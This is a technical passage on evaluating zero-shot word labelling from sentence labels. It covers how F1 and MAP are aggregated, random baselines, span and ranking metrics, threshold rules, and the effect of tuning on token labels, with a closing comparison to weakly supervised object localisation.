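The F1 for a whole test set can be the average of the sentences' F1 scores, or it can be computed once from the true positives, false positives and false negatives totaled over all sentences. *Sequence labeler* and Mihaila both use the totals.

Suppose one sentence has one error, which the method finds, and another has eight errors, of which it finds two. The method marks no correct words as errors. F1 is 1 for the first sentence and 4/10 = 0.4 for the second, so the average is 0.7. Adding the counts from both sentences gives three true positives and six false negatives, for an F1 of 6/12 = 0.5. Computing F1 from these totals gives sentences with many positive words more weight than they have in the average, which weights all sentences equally.

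Averaging F1 across sentences also needs a rule for sentences with no positive words. If the method marks nothing in such a sentence, its labels are perfect, but the formula gives 0/0. F1 is 0 whether it marks one word or ten. Computing F1 from total counts across all sentences avoids this problem, and ten false positives then lower F1 more than one does.

When a model is trained several times, the average of its F1 scores generally differs from the F1 computed from its averaged precision and recall. Rei and Søgaard, for example, trained each model five times and averaged the results. On FCE, they report a precision of 28.04%, a recall of 29.91% and an F1 of 28.27% for their soft-attention model, although the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 28.94%.

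AP is undefined for a sentence without positive words, because its formula divides by *k*. A program can skip such sentences, count them as 0 or count them as 1. It can also rank all the words of the test set in one list and compute a single AP. Neither Rei and Søgaard nor Bujel and colleagues state which method they used, but readers can infer it by comparing the reported scores with what random guessing would get.

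### Chance levels

#### F1

If a share *p* of the words is positive, marking every word gives a precision of *p* and a recall of 1. F1 is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

Marking words at random does worse than marking every word. If each word has a probability *q* of being marked, precision is still about *p*, the fraction of words that are positive, but recall falls to *q*. F1 is then about 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*), which is highest when *q* is 1. Mihaila's random baseline sets *q* to the base rate of the training data. If the test data has the same base rate, the expected F1 is only about *p*, which is roughly half the F1 from marking every word when positive words are rare. The all-positive baseline is therefore harder to beat, and it doesn't require the base rate.

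| Dataset | Base rate | F1 of marking every word |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2010 | 0.83% | 1.6% |
| Movie reviews, positive evidence | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| Movie reviews, negative evidence | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| BEA 2019 | 10.05% | 18.3% |
| FCE | 15.2% | 26.4% |

An F1 of 28% would be far above this baseline on CoNLL 2010 but barely above it on FCE. The baseline also depends on the annotation rules. Volodina and colleagues found a 9.6% base rate in their version of FCE, where marking every token would score 17.5%.

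#### Average precision

For AP, the natural baseline puts the words in random order. Take a sentence with *n* words, *k* of them positive. The word in place *i* is positive with probability *k*/*n*. If it is, each of the *i* − 1 words above it is one of the other positive words with probability (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the expected precision at that place is

(1/*i*) × [1 + (*i* − 1)(*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1)].

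Multiplying this by *k*/*n*, adding up all the places and dividing by *k* gives

expected AP = (1/*n*) × [((*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1)) × (*n* − *H*) + *H*],

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For the Th17 sentence, *n* is 36, *k* is 2 and *H* is about 4.17. The expected AP is therefore (31.83/35 + 4.17)/36 = 0.14, about two and a half times the share of positive words.

| Text | Words | Positive words | Share positive | Expected AP |
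|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with one error | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.46 |
| Long sentence with one hedge | 36 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.12 |
| Th17 sentence | 36 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.14 |
| Movie review | 686 | 55 | 8.0% | 0.09 |

The excess over the base rate comes from random orderings that happen to place a positive word near the top. It is large in short sentences and nearly vanishes in long documents. A MAP of 0.5 would therefore be only slightly above chance on five-word sentences with one error each, but well above chance on whole reviews.

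Research on search engines and recommender systems uses similar baselines. In *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025) derive the expected value and variance of AP computed over only the top k items. The variance measures how much a random ranking's score varies by chance. For a 36-word sentence with one hedge, ordinary AP has an expected value of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so a high AP on a single sentence is weak evidence that a method ranks words well. Over 790 such sentences, the standard deviation of MAP falls to about 0.006.

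*Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) uses the expected score of a random ranking as the lower bound when rescaling MAP for document search. A simple version for words would set chance to 0 and a perfect ranking to 1. LIME's AP of 0.83 in the Th17 sentence would become (0.83 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or about 0.81. In a five-word sentence with one error, an AP of 0.5 would fall to 0.08.

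### Which sentences MAP counts

Bujel and colleagues report a random baseline for the hedging data with a precision of 0.83% and a MAP of 14.15%. If the expected AP is around 0.14 in the 790 of the 5,003 test sentences that contain a cue, as in the Th17 sentence, the possible calculations give very different results:

| Calculation | Expected MAP of random scores |
|---|---|
| One ranking of all the words in the test set | about 0.8% |
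| Average over all sentences, with 0 for those without a cue | about 2% |
| Average over all sentences, with 1 for those without a cue | about 86% |
| Average over sentences with a cue | about 14% |

Only the last calculation fits. Rei and Søgaard's results also rule out counting sentences without a cue as 0. A perfect method would then have a MAP of only 790/5,003, or 15.8%, but their supervised model has a MAP of 96.54%. Both papers therefore almost certainly average over only the sentences with a cue.

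MAP ignores the other 4,213 test sentences, so it can't detect words wrongly marked in them. At the threshold of 0.32, the attention head wrongly marks "shown" (0.67) in the factual sentence about allergic diseases. Across this sentence and the Th17 sentence, the head has one true positive ("seems"), one false positive ("shown") and one false negative ("may"), so its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.50, while its MAP stays at 1. Weighted soft attention marks nothing in the factual sentence, so its F1 stays at 0.80, and its MAP is also 1.

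MAP therefore measures how well a method finds the cues in sentences known to contain at least one. That suits someone who wants to know where to look in a sentence flagged by a reliable classifier. The false alarms matter for a word labeller that has to work on all sentences, and F1 computed from totals includes them.

### Other ranking and span metrics

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. AP is one way to calculate that area, so the two are nearly the same for a single sentence. They can differ much more when AUPRC uses a single ranking of the words from many sentences, because scores then have to be comparable between sentences. In the two-sentence example, "shown" would rank above both real cues, so the attention head's AP over the combined list could be at most (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the base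 rate. In Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 tests on movie reviews, 31.4% of the words count as evidence, and random scores had an AUPRC of 0.316.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the base rate, which makes datasets easier to compare. But when positive words are rare, ranking a few negative words above them barely lowers AUROC. The Th17 sentence has 2 × 34 = 68 pairs of a cue and a non-cue word, and LIME misorders only one, scoring "seems" below "to". LIME's AUROC on this sentence is therefore 67/68, or 0.99, although its AP is 0.83.

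Mihaila's comparison shows that F1 and AUROC can rank methods differently. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to turn a transformer's attention into word scores, using word labels from two tasks and testing on a third. ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, but some gradient-based methods had a slightly higher AUROC on two of them. Mihaila concludes that ExpNet is better at choosing the right set of words, while the gradient-based methods may be better at ordering them.

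Part of the difference probably comes from the cut-offs. On the grammar task, Mihaila marked the 15 words that each existing method scored highest. That must have been nearly every word in most sentences, since these methods found 88% to 100% of the words that annotators marked. Raw attention had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.214. The F1 formula for marking every word gives 2 × 0.214/1.214 = 0.353, which is raw attention's published F1. All twelve existing methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36. ExpNet used a threshold of 0.5 instead and scored 0.468, so its lead on this task is weak evidence that it ranks words better.

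Brinner and Zarrieß report two versions of F1 that avoid choosing one cut-off. The first marks the top 5% of words, then the top 10%, and so on up to 95%, and averages the 19 F1 scores. When positive words are rare, even a perfect ranking scores low, because most of the cut-offs mark far too many words. A perfect ranking of the Th17 sentence would score about 0.29. The second version marks exactly as many words as the annotators did. On the same sentence, weighted soft attention and the attention head would both score 1, while LIME would score 0.5 because it would mark "may" and "to". No real labeller knows the correct number of words in advance, so this version tests ranking, even though it is called F1.

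Span metrics compare whole phrases using intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of words two spans share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. If annotators mark "raises the question of" and a method marks "raises the question", the IoU is 3/4. To get precision, Brinner and Zarrieß find the best-matching annotated span for each predicted span and average the IoU values. For recall, they find the best-matching predicted span for each annotated span and average those values. They then combine precision and recall as in ordinary F1.

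Weighted soft attention marks "may not" and "seems" in the Th17 sentence. "May not" has an IoU of 1/2 with the annotated "may", and "seems" matches exactly, so precision, recall and IoU-F1 are all 0.75. Another common version of the metric counts each span as correct or incorrect based on an IoU cut-off, such as 50%. The result for "may not" would then depend on whether an IoU of exactly 50% counts as correct. Span metrics suit the movie reviews better than single-word hedges, because one extra word halves the IoU of a single-word hedge.

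These metrics can give very different results for the same models. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on posts in which three annotators had marked the words behind their judgments. One version learned from the words most annotators marked and another from the words any annotator marked.

| Training words | Token F1 | IoU-F1 | AUPRC |
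|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by most annotators | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.745 |
| Marked by any annotator | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.239 |

The second version is slightly better by token F1, far better by IoU-F1 and far worse by AUPRC. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so the small gap in token F1 could easily be noise. The other two gaps are much larger, so either version could look like the clear winner if a paper reported only IoU-F1 or only AUPRC.

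## Setting a threshold without token labels

F1 requires yes-or-no labels, so the word scores need a threshold, and no single value suits every method or dataset. When Bujel and colleagues used word labels to find the best threshold for LIME, it was 0.2 on the hedging data, 0.01 on BEA 2019 and 0.001 on FCE. For attention heads, it was 0.32 on the hedging data and 0.08 on both grammar datasets. In the strict version of the task, the threshold has to be set without word labels.

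### The threshold that gives the best F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. Calibrated means, for example, that 30% of the words with a score of 0.3 are positive.

This follows from the formula for F1, whose numerator is twice the number of true positives and whose denominator is the number of marked words plus the number of positive words. Marking one more word, with probability *s* of being positive, adds 2*s* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1, so *s* must be greater than F1/2.

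Suppose a test set has 1,000 words. A hundred of them score 0.9, a hundred 0.6, a hundred 0.4, a hundred 0.3, and the other 600 score 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, 250 of the words are positive.

| Lowest score marked | Words marked | True positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 150 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 190 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 220 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.40 |

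The best F1 is 0.69, so the threshold should be about 0.35, which is between 0.4 and 0.3 as the table suggests.

For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, and if the best F1 is 0.3, it is 0.15. The threshold is usually lower when positive words are rare, because they are harder to find. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) extends the result to other F-scores. For F0.5, which penalises false alarms more than F1 does, the upper limit is 0.8.

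The best threshold also depends on the other words in the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest score in its batch. If all the other items have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same item counts as negative.

If a method's scores carry no information about which words are evidence, marking every word maximises F1. The calibrated score for each word is then the base rate, *p*. Marking every word gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and the optimal threshold is half of that, *p*/(1 + *p*). This is less than *p*, so every word passes. Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can therefore make uninformative scores give the same output as the all-positive baseline.

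If the scores were calibrated, we could choose a threshold without word labels, using only the scores as in the table above. But scores in zero-shot labelling are rarely calibrated. For example, soft attention gave a score of 0.99 to 33 non-hedge words in the Th17 sentence. Lipton and colleagues have a more general rule for uncalibrated scores, but it depends on the ratio of positive to negative words at each score, and estimating that ratio requires word labels.

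A bad threshold can substantially lower F1. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset with few positive examples on which the best classifier had an F1 of 58.0% without threshold tuning. Tuning raised two of the classifiers to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data.

### The 0.5 boundary

The simplest rule is to mark a word as positive if its sigmoid score is above 0.5. This relies on the minimum and maximum losses having put positive words above that value and the rest below it, but the number of words above 0.5 can vary a lot between models.

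Published results show how much. The share of words that a method marks equals the base rate times recall, divided by precision. On FCE, Rei and Søgaard's LSTM marked about 16% of the words, close to the true 15.2%. Weighted soft attention, with the same boundary on the same test set, marked about 62%. (These shares are approximate, since both papers average over five training runs.)

The transformer still had the higher F1, at 33% against 28%. If the best possible F1 is about a third, a calibrated labeller should mark any word with more than a one-in-six chance of being an error. The average word in FCE already has almost that chance, so the transformer's higher F1 is less surprising than it looks.

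On the hedging data, the extra marking did hurt F1. Weighted soft attention ranked the cues better than the LSTM (MAP of 91% against 88%), but its F1 was lower (67% against 72%). Bujel and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble finding a good decision boundary. Some of the gap may also come from false alarms in factual sentences, which MAP does not count.

### Words that stand out in their sentence

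Gradient lengths have no natural midpoint, so Rei and Søgaard looked for outliers. They fitted a normal distribution to the gradient lengths in each sentence and marked words more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean as positive. The rule assumes that positive words are few and that their gradients are much longer than those of other words.

In a normal distribution, 6.7% of values lie above that threshold, whatever the sentence contains. Based on the published precision and recall, the rule marked roughly that share in both datasets, with about 6% to 8% of words in the hedging data, where 0.83% are cues, and about 8% to 10% in FCE, where 15.2% are errors. On the hedging data it found 67% to 71% of the cues, but over 90% of the words it marked were wrong. On FCE it found only 16% to 18% of the errors. The poor precision on hedges comes mostly from the threshold, because the same gradient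 scores ranked the words with a MAP of 78% to 80%.

The rule can mark a word even when all the lengths in a sentence are very similar, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. If nine words score 0.100 and one scores 0.101, the last is three standard deviations above the mean and the rule marks it. Rei and Søgaard say the rule marks nothing in such sentences, which isn't quite right. Factual sentences therefore get false alarms even when their scores hardly vary.

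The rule can never mark more than 31% of the words in a sentence, so it also fails when too many of them are positive. If "may" has a high score in "Cells may divide twice" and the other three words share a low one, "may" is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule marks it. If "may" and "possibly" share the high score in "Cells may possibly divide", each is only 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the rule misses both.

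### The sign of a contribution

If a method gives words positive and negative scores, the threshold can also be set at zero, as Schmaltz does. This assumes that any word that pushes the classifier towards a positive label is itself positive, and that zero is neutral. The bias terms and the design of the filters can both affect how many words score above zero. A threshold of zero marked about 35% of the words in FCE with filters of widths three to five over BERT's vectors, but about 12% with single-word filters, although the two models classified sentences equally well.

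The type of text also matters. Schmaltz tested a version of the model with extra minimum and maximum training, keeping the boundary at zero throughout. Adding 2,000 correct news sentences to the test set lowered precision from 55% to 25%, because the model marked many correct words in the news as errors. When the training data also included 50,000 correct news sentences, precision rose to 62% but recall fell from 29% to 12%. Schmaltz suspects that so many correct sentences pushed the word scores down.

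The sign is even less useful with LIME, which gives many irrelevant words a small positive score. In the Th17 sentence, 26 of the 36 words and punctuation marks score at least 0.01.

### The median and other fixed shares

Some researchers mark a set share of each text so that the threshold doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. To evaluate explanations of hate-speech classifiers, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, set negative scores to zero and mark every word that scores at or above the median for its post.

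The rule always marks at least half the words in a post. If more than half the scores are negative, the median is zero and the rule marks every word.

The median rule marks half the words, which is far too many for most tasks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports the average share of annotated words in several datasets, which ranges from 1% for some types of grammatical phrase to 46% for sentiment in short movie-review snippets. In HateXplain, which Talukdar and colleagues use, it is 19%. In a post where 19% of the words are annotated, a method that marks half the words, including every annotated one, has an intersection over union of 0.19/0.5 = 0.38. Talukdar and colleagues report averages of 0.23 to 0.34 for whole posts, so the median rule may explain much of the gap from a perfect score. They acknowledge that the metric is sensitive to thresholding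 when annotators mark few words. On the hedging data, the median rule couldn't reach an F1 above about 3%, even with a perfect ranking.

A better share of words to mark might come from outside knowledge, such as a linguist's estimate of how often scientists hedge. Measuring the share on the dataset's own word annotations would be a form of tuning. The estimate has to be fairly accurate, because if 1% of words are positive and the method marks 5%, F1 can't exceed 0.33.

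Marking a fixed share of the words in each sentence, even if that share is right on average, marks words in sentences that contain no evidence. Taking the highest-scoring 1% of words across the whole test set would avoid this, but it requires scores to be comparable between sentences. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, note that attribution scores tend to get smaller as sentences get longer. A single cut-off would therefore favour words in short sentences.

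The table applies these rules to the Th17 sentence's published scores, which are rounded to two decimals. The hedges in this sentence are "may" and "seems".

| Rule | LIME marks | F1 | Attention head marks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | may | 0.67 | may, seems | 1.00 |
| Above zero | 26 words | 0.14 | all 36 words | 0.11 |
| At or above the median | 18 words | 0.20 | 18 words | 0.20 |
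| Highest 10% (four words) | may, to, seems, not | 0.67 | seems, may, full stop, to | 0.67 |

The outlier rule works perfectly for the attention head here. But all four rules, applied to the head's scores, mark "shown" in the factual sentence about allergic diseases.

### Choosing a threshold from sentence labels

Sentence labels can also help set the threshold. We can predict that a sentence is positive if at least one of its words scores above a threshold θ, then choose the θ whose predictions best match the sentence labels in the development set. This method uses no word labels and follows from the rule that links sentence and word labels.

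The following example uses six invented sentences to illustrate the method, which isn't an established one. Rei and Søgaard, Bujel and colleagues, and Schmaltz didn't choose their thresholds this way. Every word that isn't listed scores below 0.2.

| Sentence | Label | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cells may possibly divide | uncertain | may 0.9, possibly 0.5 |
| Results suggest it might help | uncertain | suggest 0.8, might 0.4 |
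| Perhaps it works | uncertain | Perhaps 0.7 |
| Mice were not treated | factual | not 0.6 |
| The virus infects cells | factual | virus 0.3 |
| Cells divide twice | factual | twice 0.2 |

| Threshold | Sentences classified correctly | Hedges found | False alarms | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
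| 0.75 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.57 |

A threshold of 0.65 scores best on the sentence labels, and it finds exactly one hedge in each uncertain sentence. The best threshold for words is 0.35. Lowering the threshold to find "possibly" and "might" does not improve sentence classification, because the sentences containing them are already classified correctly. It also marks "not", which causes a factual sentence to be misclassified.

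*On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) describes the same imbalance for multiple-instance learning in general. A missed item often doesn't change the prediction for a positive bag, but one false alarm is enough to change it for a negative bag. The paper advises caution with item labels from a classifier optimised for bags.

The problem gets worse as texts get longer. If a method wrongly marks 1% of negative words, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 22% of 25-word factual sentences. In a 686-word review without any evidence, it would almost certainly mark something. The sentence-label rule would then raise the threshold to prevent an error rate that hardly matters for word labels.

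*Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a criterion that partly corrects this. The criterion was designed to adjust a bag classifier's threshold for labelling items, and it scores each positive bag as a whole but each item in a negative bag separately. In the example, marking "not" would count as one mistake among 11 factual words instead of one among three factual sentences. But finding a second hedge would still not improve the score, so 0.65 would remain the best threshold.

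How much this matters depends on the data. Many uncertain sentences in the biology papers probably have only one cue, so finding one word per sentence may be nearly enough. In FCE, if sentences with and without errors are equally long, about 22% of the words in an incorrect sentence are errors, and a threshold that finds only the clearest error in each sentence would miss most of them. The rule has no sound basis for sentiment, because a negative tweet can contain positive words.

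### Letting the scores decide how many words to mark

Kamp and colleagues (2023) propose choosing, for each text, how many words to mark based on the shape of its scores. Their method marks peaks, which are words whose scores are higher than both neighbours' scores and above the sentence's mean. This assumes that each piece of evidence produces one peak, so marking the words beside it would be redundant.

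Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of sentences in which annotators had highlighted about four words on average, with a standard deviation of three. The rule selected between 4.5 and 7.3 words on average, depending on the attribution method. They consider this close to the human number, although 7.3 is nearly twice as many.

They mainly measured whether different attribution methods selected the same words. When comparing two methods, they gave a word 1 if both selected it and 0.5 if only one did, then averaged these scores. The average ranges from 0.5, when the methods have no words in common, to 1, when they select the same ones. For gradient times input, peak selection raised the total agreement with other methods by 0.10 compared with always marking one word, but by only 0.01 compared with marking five. Beyond five words there was no gain.

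Two methods can also agree more just because both select more words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, checked for this by shuffling each method's scores within every sentence and measuring how well the original selection agreed with the shuffled one. Integrated gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60, but with other methods at only 0.58 to 0.59. For gradient times input, agreement was 0.59 with its shuffled scores and 0.56 to 0.60 with other methods. Much of the agreement for these two methods was therefore no better than chance.

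Kamp and colleagues then tried other cut-offs for the peaks, including the median and the mean plus or minus one or two standard deviations. The best was the mean of the positive scores. It reduced the average number of words selected with integrated gradients from 7.3 to 3.5, and every method passed the shuffling test. They recommend this version, but the test mostly concerns agreement between methods, so it doesn't show that annotators would mark the same words.

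Peak selection can also miss a hedge when a neighbouring word scores higher. In the Th17 sentence, the original version picks out both hedges from the attention head's scores. With LIME's scores, it marks "may", "to", "is" and two occurrences of "the", but skips "seems" because the next word, "to", scores slightly higher. Using the mean of the positive scores wouldn't help, since "seems" still isn't a peak. Because almost any uneven set of scores has a peak above its mean, the rule will usually mark something in a factual sentence too.

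## What changes when token labels are used for tuning

Many methods that train without word labels still use some to choose their settings. These methods fit Rei and Søgaard's definition of zero-shot, which only concerns training, but they still need people to label words. Comparing a method tuned on word labels with one that isn't is unfair, and the labels might have been more useful as training data.

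### Where the labels come in

In 2021, Bujel and colleagues used word labels to make four choices. They set the thresholds for LIME and the attention heads by token F1 on the development set. They chose among the 144 attention heads in the standard version of RoBERTa by MAP on the same set. They tried four values of β, the power that sharpens weighted soft attention, and chose 2 because it improved word labelling without harming sentence classification. They gave each word the highest score among its fragments because this worked well on the development sets.

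They acknowledge that LIME and attention heads can't be used in a truly zero-shot setting because their thresholds are tuned, and they say that soft attention needs no such tuning. Its threshold does stay at 0.5, but β and the merging rule still depended on word labels. This probably gave soft attention only a small advantage, since there were only four values of β to choose from.

The choice of head probably matters more. LIME's MAP requires no tuning, because MAP needs no threshold and LIME's scores come only from the classifier's outputs. But the MAP for attention heads comes from the best of 144 heads, chosen using word labels, and a user without labels wouldn't know which head to use.

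Bujel and colleagues point out that Thorne and colleagues also used token labels to tune their LIME results on sentence pairs, because they chose the threshold using token F1 on the development set.

In 2023, Bujel and colleagues called their work on long documents unsupervised, but they based *k*, the share of tokens that ranked soft attention treats as evidence, on the share of annotated words in the dataset. They used the same share to set how many tokens their Longformer attention baseline marks. This is only one number per dataset, but ranked soft attention uses it during training, so it affects every token score as well as the cut-off.

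*Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) evaluates explanations for classifiers that recognise what a user is asking for. It marks the five highest-scoring words in each request because the reference explanations usually have four or five words. Brinner and Zarrieß's discrete token F1 relies more on the annotations, since it marks exactly as many words in each test text as the annotators did.

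| Choice | Work | Source of the information | Scores affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for LIME and attention heads | Bujel and colleagues, 2021 | development set | F1 |
| Attention head | Bujel and colleagues, 2021 | development set | F1 and MAP |
| β and the merging of fragments | Bujel and colleagues, 2021 | development set | F1 and MAP |
| *k* in ranked soft attention | Bujel and colleagues, 2023 | annotated share of the dataset | F1 and MAP |
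| *k* in the attention baseline | Bujel and colleagues, 2023 | annotated share of the dataset | F1 |
| Five words per request | *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* | usual length of the reference explanations | F1 |
| Number of words in each text | Brinner and Zarrieß | each test text | F1 |

### Development labels and test labels

If a threshold is tuned on a development set and the test sentences play no part in choosing it, the test score is a fair estimate of how the tuned labeller would do on similar text. But that score is for a method that needs word labels. To tune in the same way, a user would have to label the words in a development set, which had about 1,450 sentences for the hedging data, 2,222 for FCE and 3,430 for BEA 2019.

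Labels from the test set are a bigger problem because they give a method information that no user will have. On the Th17 sentence and the factual sentence about allergic diseases together, the attention head has an F1 of 0.50 with its tuned threshold. If the number of words it marks in each sentence is instead set to the number the annotators marked, it marks its top two words in the first sentence, which are the two hedges, and nothing in the second. The same scores then give a perfect F1. Using the counts removes every false alarm in texts without positive words, because the count for those texts is zero.

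Brinner and Zarrieß give all their methods the annotators' counts, which keeps the comparison fair but changes the scores. On the movie reviews, their self-training method scores 0.544 with these counts and 0.466 when they average F1 over 19 fixed shares of the text. LIME scores 0.369 and 0.361 respectively. The counts help a good ranking much more than a poor one. Neither 0.544 nor 0.369 is comparable with the F1 of a labeller that has to set its own threshold.

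### A tuned threshold can still fail

A method tuned on token labels should at least match the baseline of marking every word, because a low enough threshold does the same thing. On BEA 2019, Bujel and colleagues report that LIME had a test F1 of only 2.09% with a tuned threshold of 0.010, whereas marking every word would score about 18%. LIME's precision was 13.49% and its recall 1.13%, so it marked fewer than one word in a hundred, although about one in ten was an error.

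A likely explanation for LIME's low recall is that the search didn't try low enough thresholds. Many LIME scores are negative, so a search over positive values can't reach the point where every word counts as an error. LIME's scores for grammar can also be tiny. In the FCE sentence about "shutel buses", they all round to 0.00, so a threshold of 0.010 would mark no words. The ranking can't explain the low recall, because LIME's MAP was 31.41%, a little better than the 27.01% of random scores, so its scores contained some information. The test set also includes essays by native speakers, which the development set lacks, but these make up less than a quarter of the sentences. Even if LIME found no errors in them, its recall on the rest would probably be under 2%.

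The same check raises doubts about the tuning on FCE, where marking every word scores 26.4%, higher than both LIME (24.6%) and the best attention head (24.3%). The threshold search should therefore always include a threshold that marks every word.

### Tuning one number with 1,000 sentences

Schmaltz used 1,000 word-labelled sentences from FCE's development set to tune a single offset in the convolutional labeller for the best F0.5, which favours precision. The offset changes how far a word's positive sum has to exceed its negative sum.

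| Model | Offset | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters of widths three to five | none | 26.76 | 61.82 | 30.2 | 37.4 |
| Filters of widths three to five | tuned | 47.11 | 28.83 | 41.81 | 35.8 |
| Single-word filters | none | 47.67 | 36.70 | 44.98 | 41.5 |
| Single-word filters | tuned | 63.89 | 23.27 | 47.36 | 34.1 |

Some of these values follow from the published precision and recall, including the 30.2 for the wider filters and both F1 scores after tuning.

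The single-word filters lead by almost 15 points of F0.5 without tuning and by less than 6 with it. Most of the original gap therefore came from where each model's boundary happened to fall, rather than from how well the model separated errors from correct words. Tuning only the wider filters on the labels would have cut the lead to 3 points, and tuning only the single-word filters would have raised it to 17.

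Tuning also lowered F1 for both models, by more than 7 points for the single-word filters. A threshold tuned for one metric can be a poor choice for another, so a paper that tunes for F0.5 and also reports F1 will report a lower F1 than its labeller could reach. Schmaltz lists the tuned models separately from the zero-shot ones, so readers can see which results needed word labels. The experiment doesn't test how well the same 1,000 sentences would have worked as training data, but research on images has made that comparison.

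### Locating objects in images

Weakly supervised object localisation is the image version of zero-shot sequence labelling. For example, a model learns only which images contain a duck and then has to show where the duck is. Image labels replace sentence labels, and pixels or small patches replace words.

The standard baseline is class activation mapping (CAM), published in 2016. CAM's classifier scores every position in the image for each class, then averages these scores to classify the whole image. The individual scores also provide a map of the object. Later methods tried to make the map cover more of the object, for example by hiding patches during training so that the classifier couldn't rely on a duck's head alone. Their published results seemed to show steady progress. On a dataset of bird photographs, the share of images in which a model got both the species and the location right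 rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that much of this progress was an illusion. The later methods had extra settings, which researchers chose using location labels. One team picked a threshold after "observing a few qualitative results", another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test set.

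#### When image labels can't identify the object

Choe and colleagues also argue mathematically that some location labels are necessary. They assume that every patch shows one cue from a fixed set, and that each cue belongs either to the object, such as a duck's head or feet, or to the background, such as sky or water. They score each patch by the exact probability that an image is labeled "duck" given that it contains that patch's cue, which is the best information image labels could provide.

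Their lemma states that a threshold can separate the object from the background perfectly if and only if

*p*(duck | *f*) / *p*(duck | *b*) ≥ 1

for every object cue *f* and every background cue *b*, leaving aside cases with zero probability. The proof is short. If every object cue scores at least as high as every background cue, the highest background score works as the threshold (the lemma assumes continuous scores, so exact ties don't matter). Conversely, if some threshold works, every object cue is on or above it and every background cue is on or below it, so the ratio can't be less than 1.

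Suppose 100 photographs carry the label "duck" and 100 don't. Water appears in 90 of the duck photographs and 10 of the others, so its score is 0.9. A duck's feet are visible in 20 of the duck photographs and 5 of the others, so their score is 0.8. Any threshold low enough to mark the feet also marks the water. A better classifier wouldn't help, because these scores are already the exact probabilities of the label given each feature.

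Choe and colleagues suggest adding duck photographs with visible feet, or photographs of water without ducks. In the example, adding 50 photographs of lakes without ducks would lower the score for water to 90/150 = 0.6, and a threshold of 0.7 would then separate the two cues.

The lemma is correct, but it applies less widely than the duck example suggests. If an image is labeled "duck" whenever any part of it shows a duck, a duck's feet guarantee the label, so they score 1 and no background cue can score higher. The example only works if the labels break that rule, as when a photograph with a duck in the corner is labeled "boat".

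The rule does hold for hedges and grammatical errors, so sentence labels can in principle be enough to find them. In practice this is difficult, because a model has to estimate the probabilities from limited data, and some harmless words will occur only in uncertain sentences by chance. For sentiment, the lemma describes a real obstacle. If "fun" often appears in tweets that are negative overall, it might have a 60% chance of being in a positive tweet, while a neutral word like "birthday" has an 80% chance. No threshold on those scores could mark "fun" without also marking "birthday". The essays in the 2023 data have the same problem.

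Adding negative examples can worsen results in text. When Schmaltz added the 50,000 correct news sentences to the training data of the model with single-word filters, its F0.5 on the original FCE test set fell from 44.98 to 39.57. Those sentences came from a different kind of writing, whereas the lemma requires negative examples that contain the misleading cues.

#### Giving every method the same labels

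To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues divided each of three datasets into three parts. They used the largest part, which has only image labels, for training, and a small part with location labels for choosing settings. The small part has 10 images per class for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), about 5 for the bird dataset and 25 for OpenImages. They kept the last part for a single final test.

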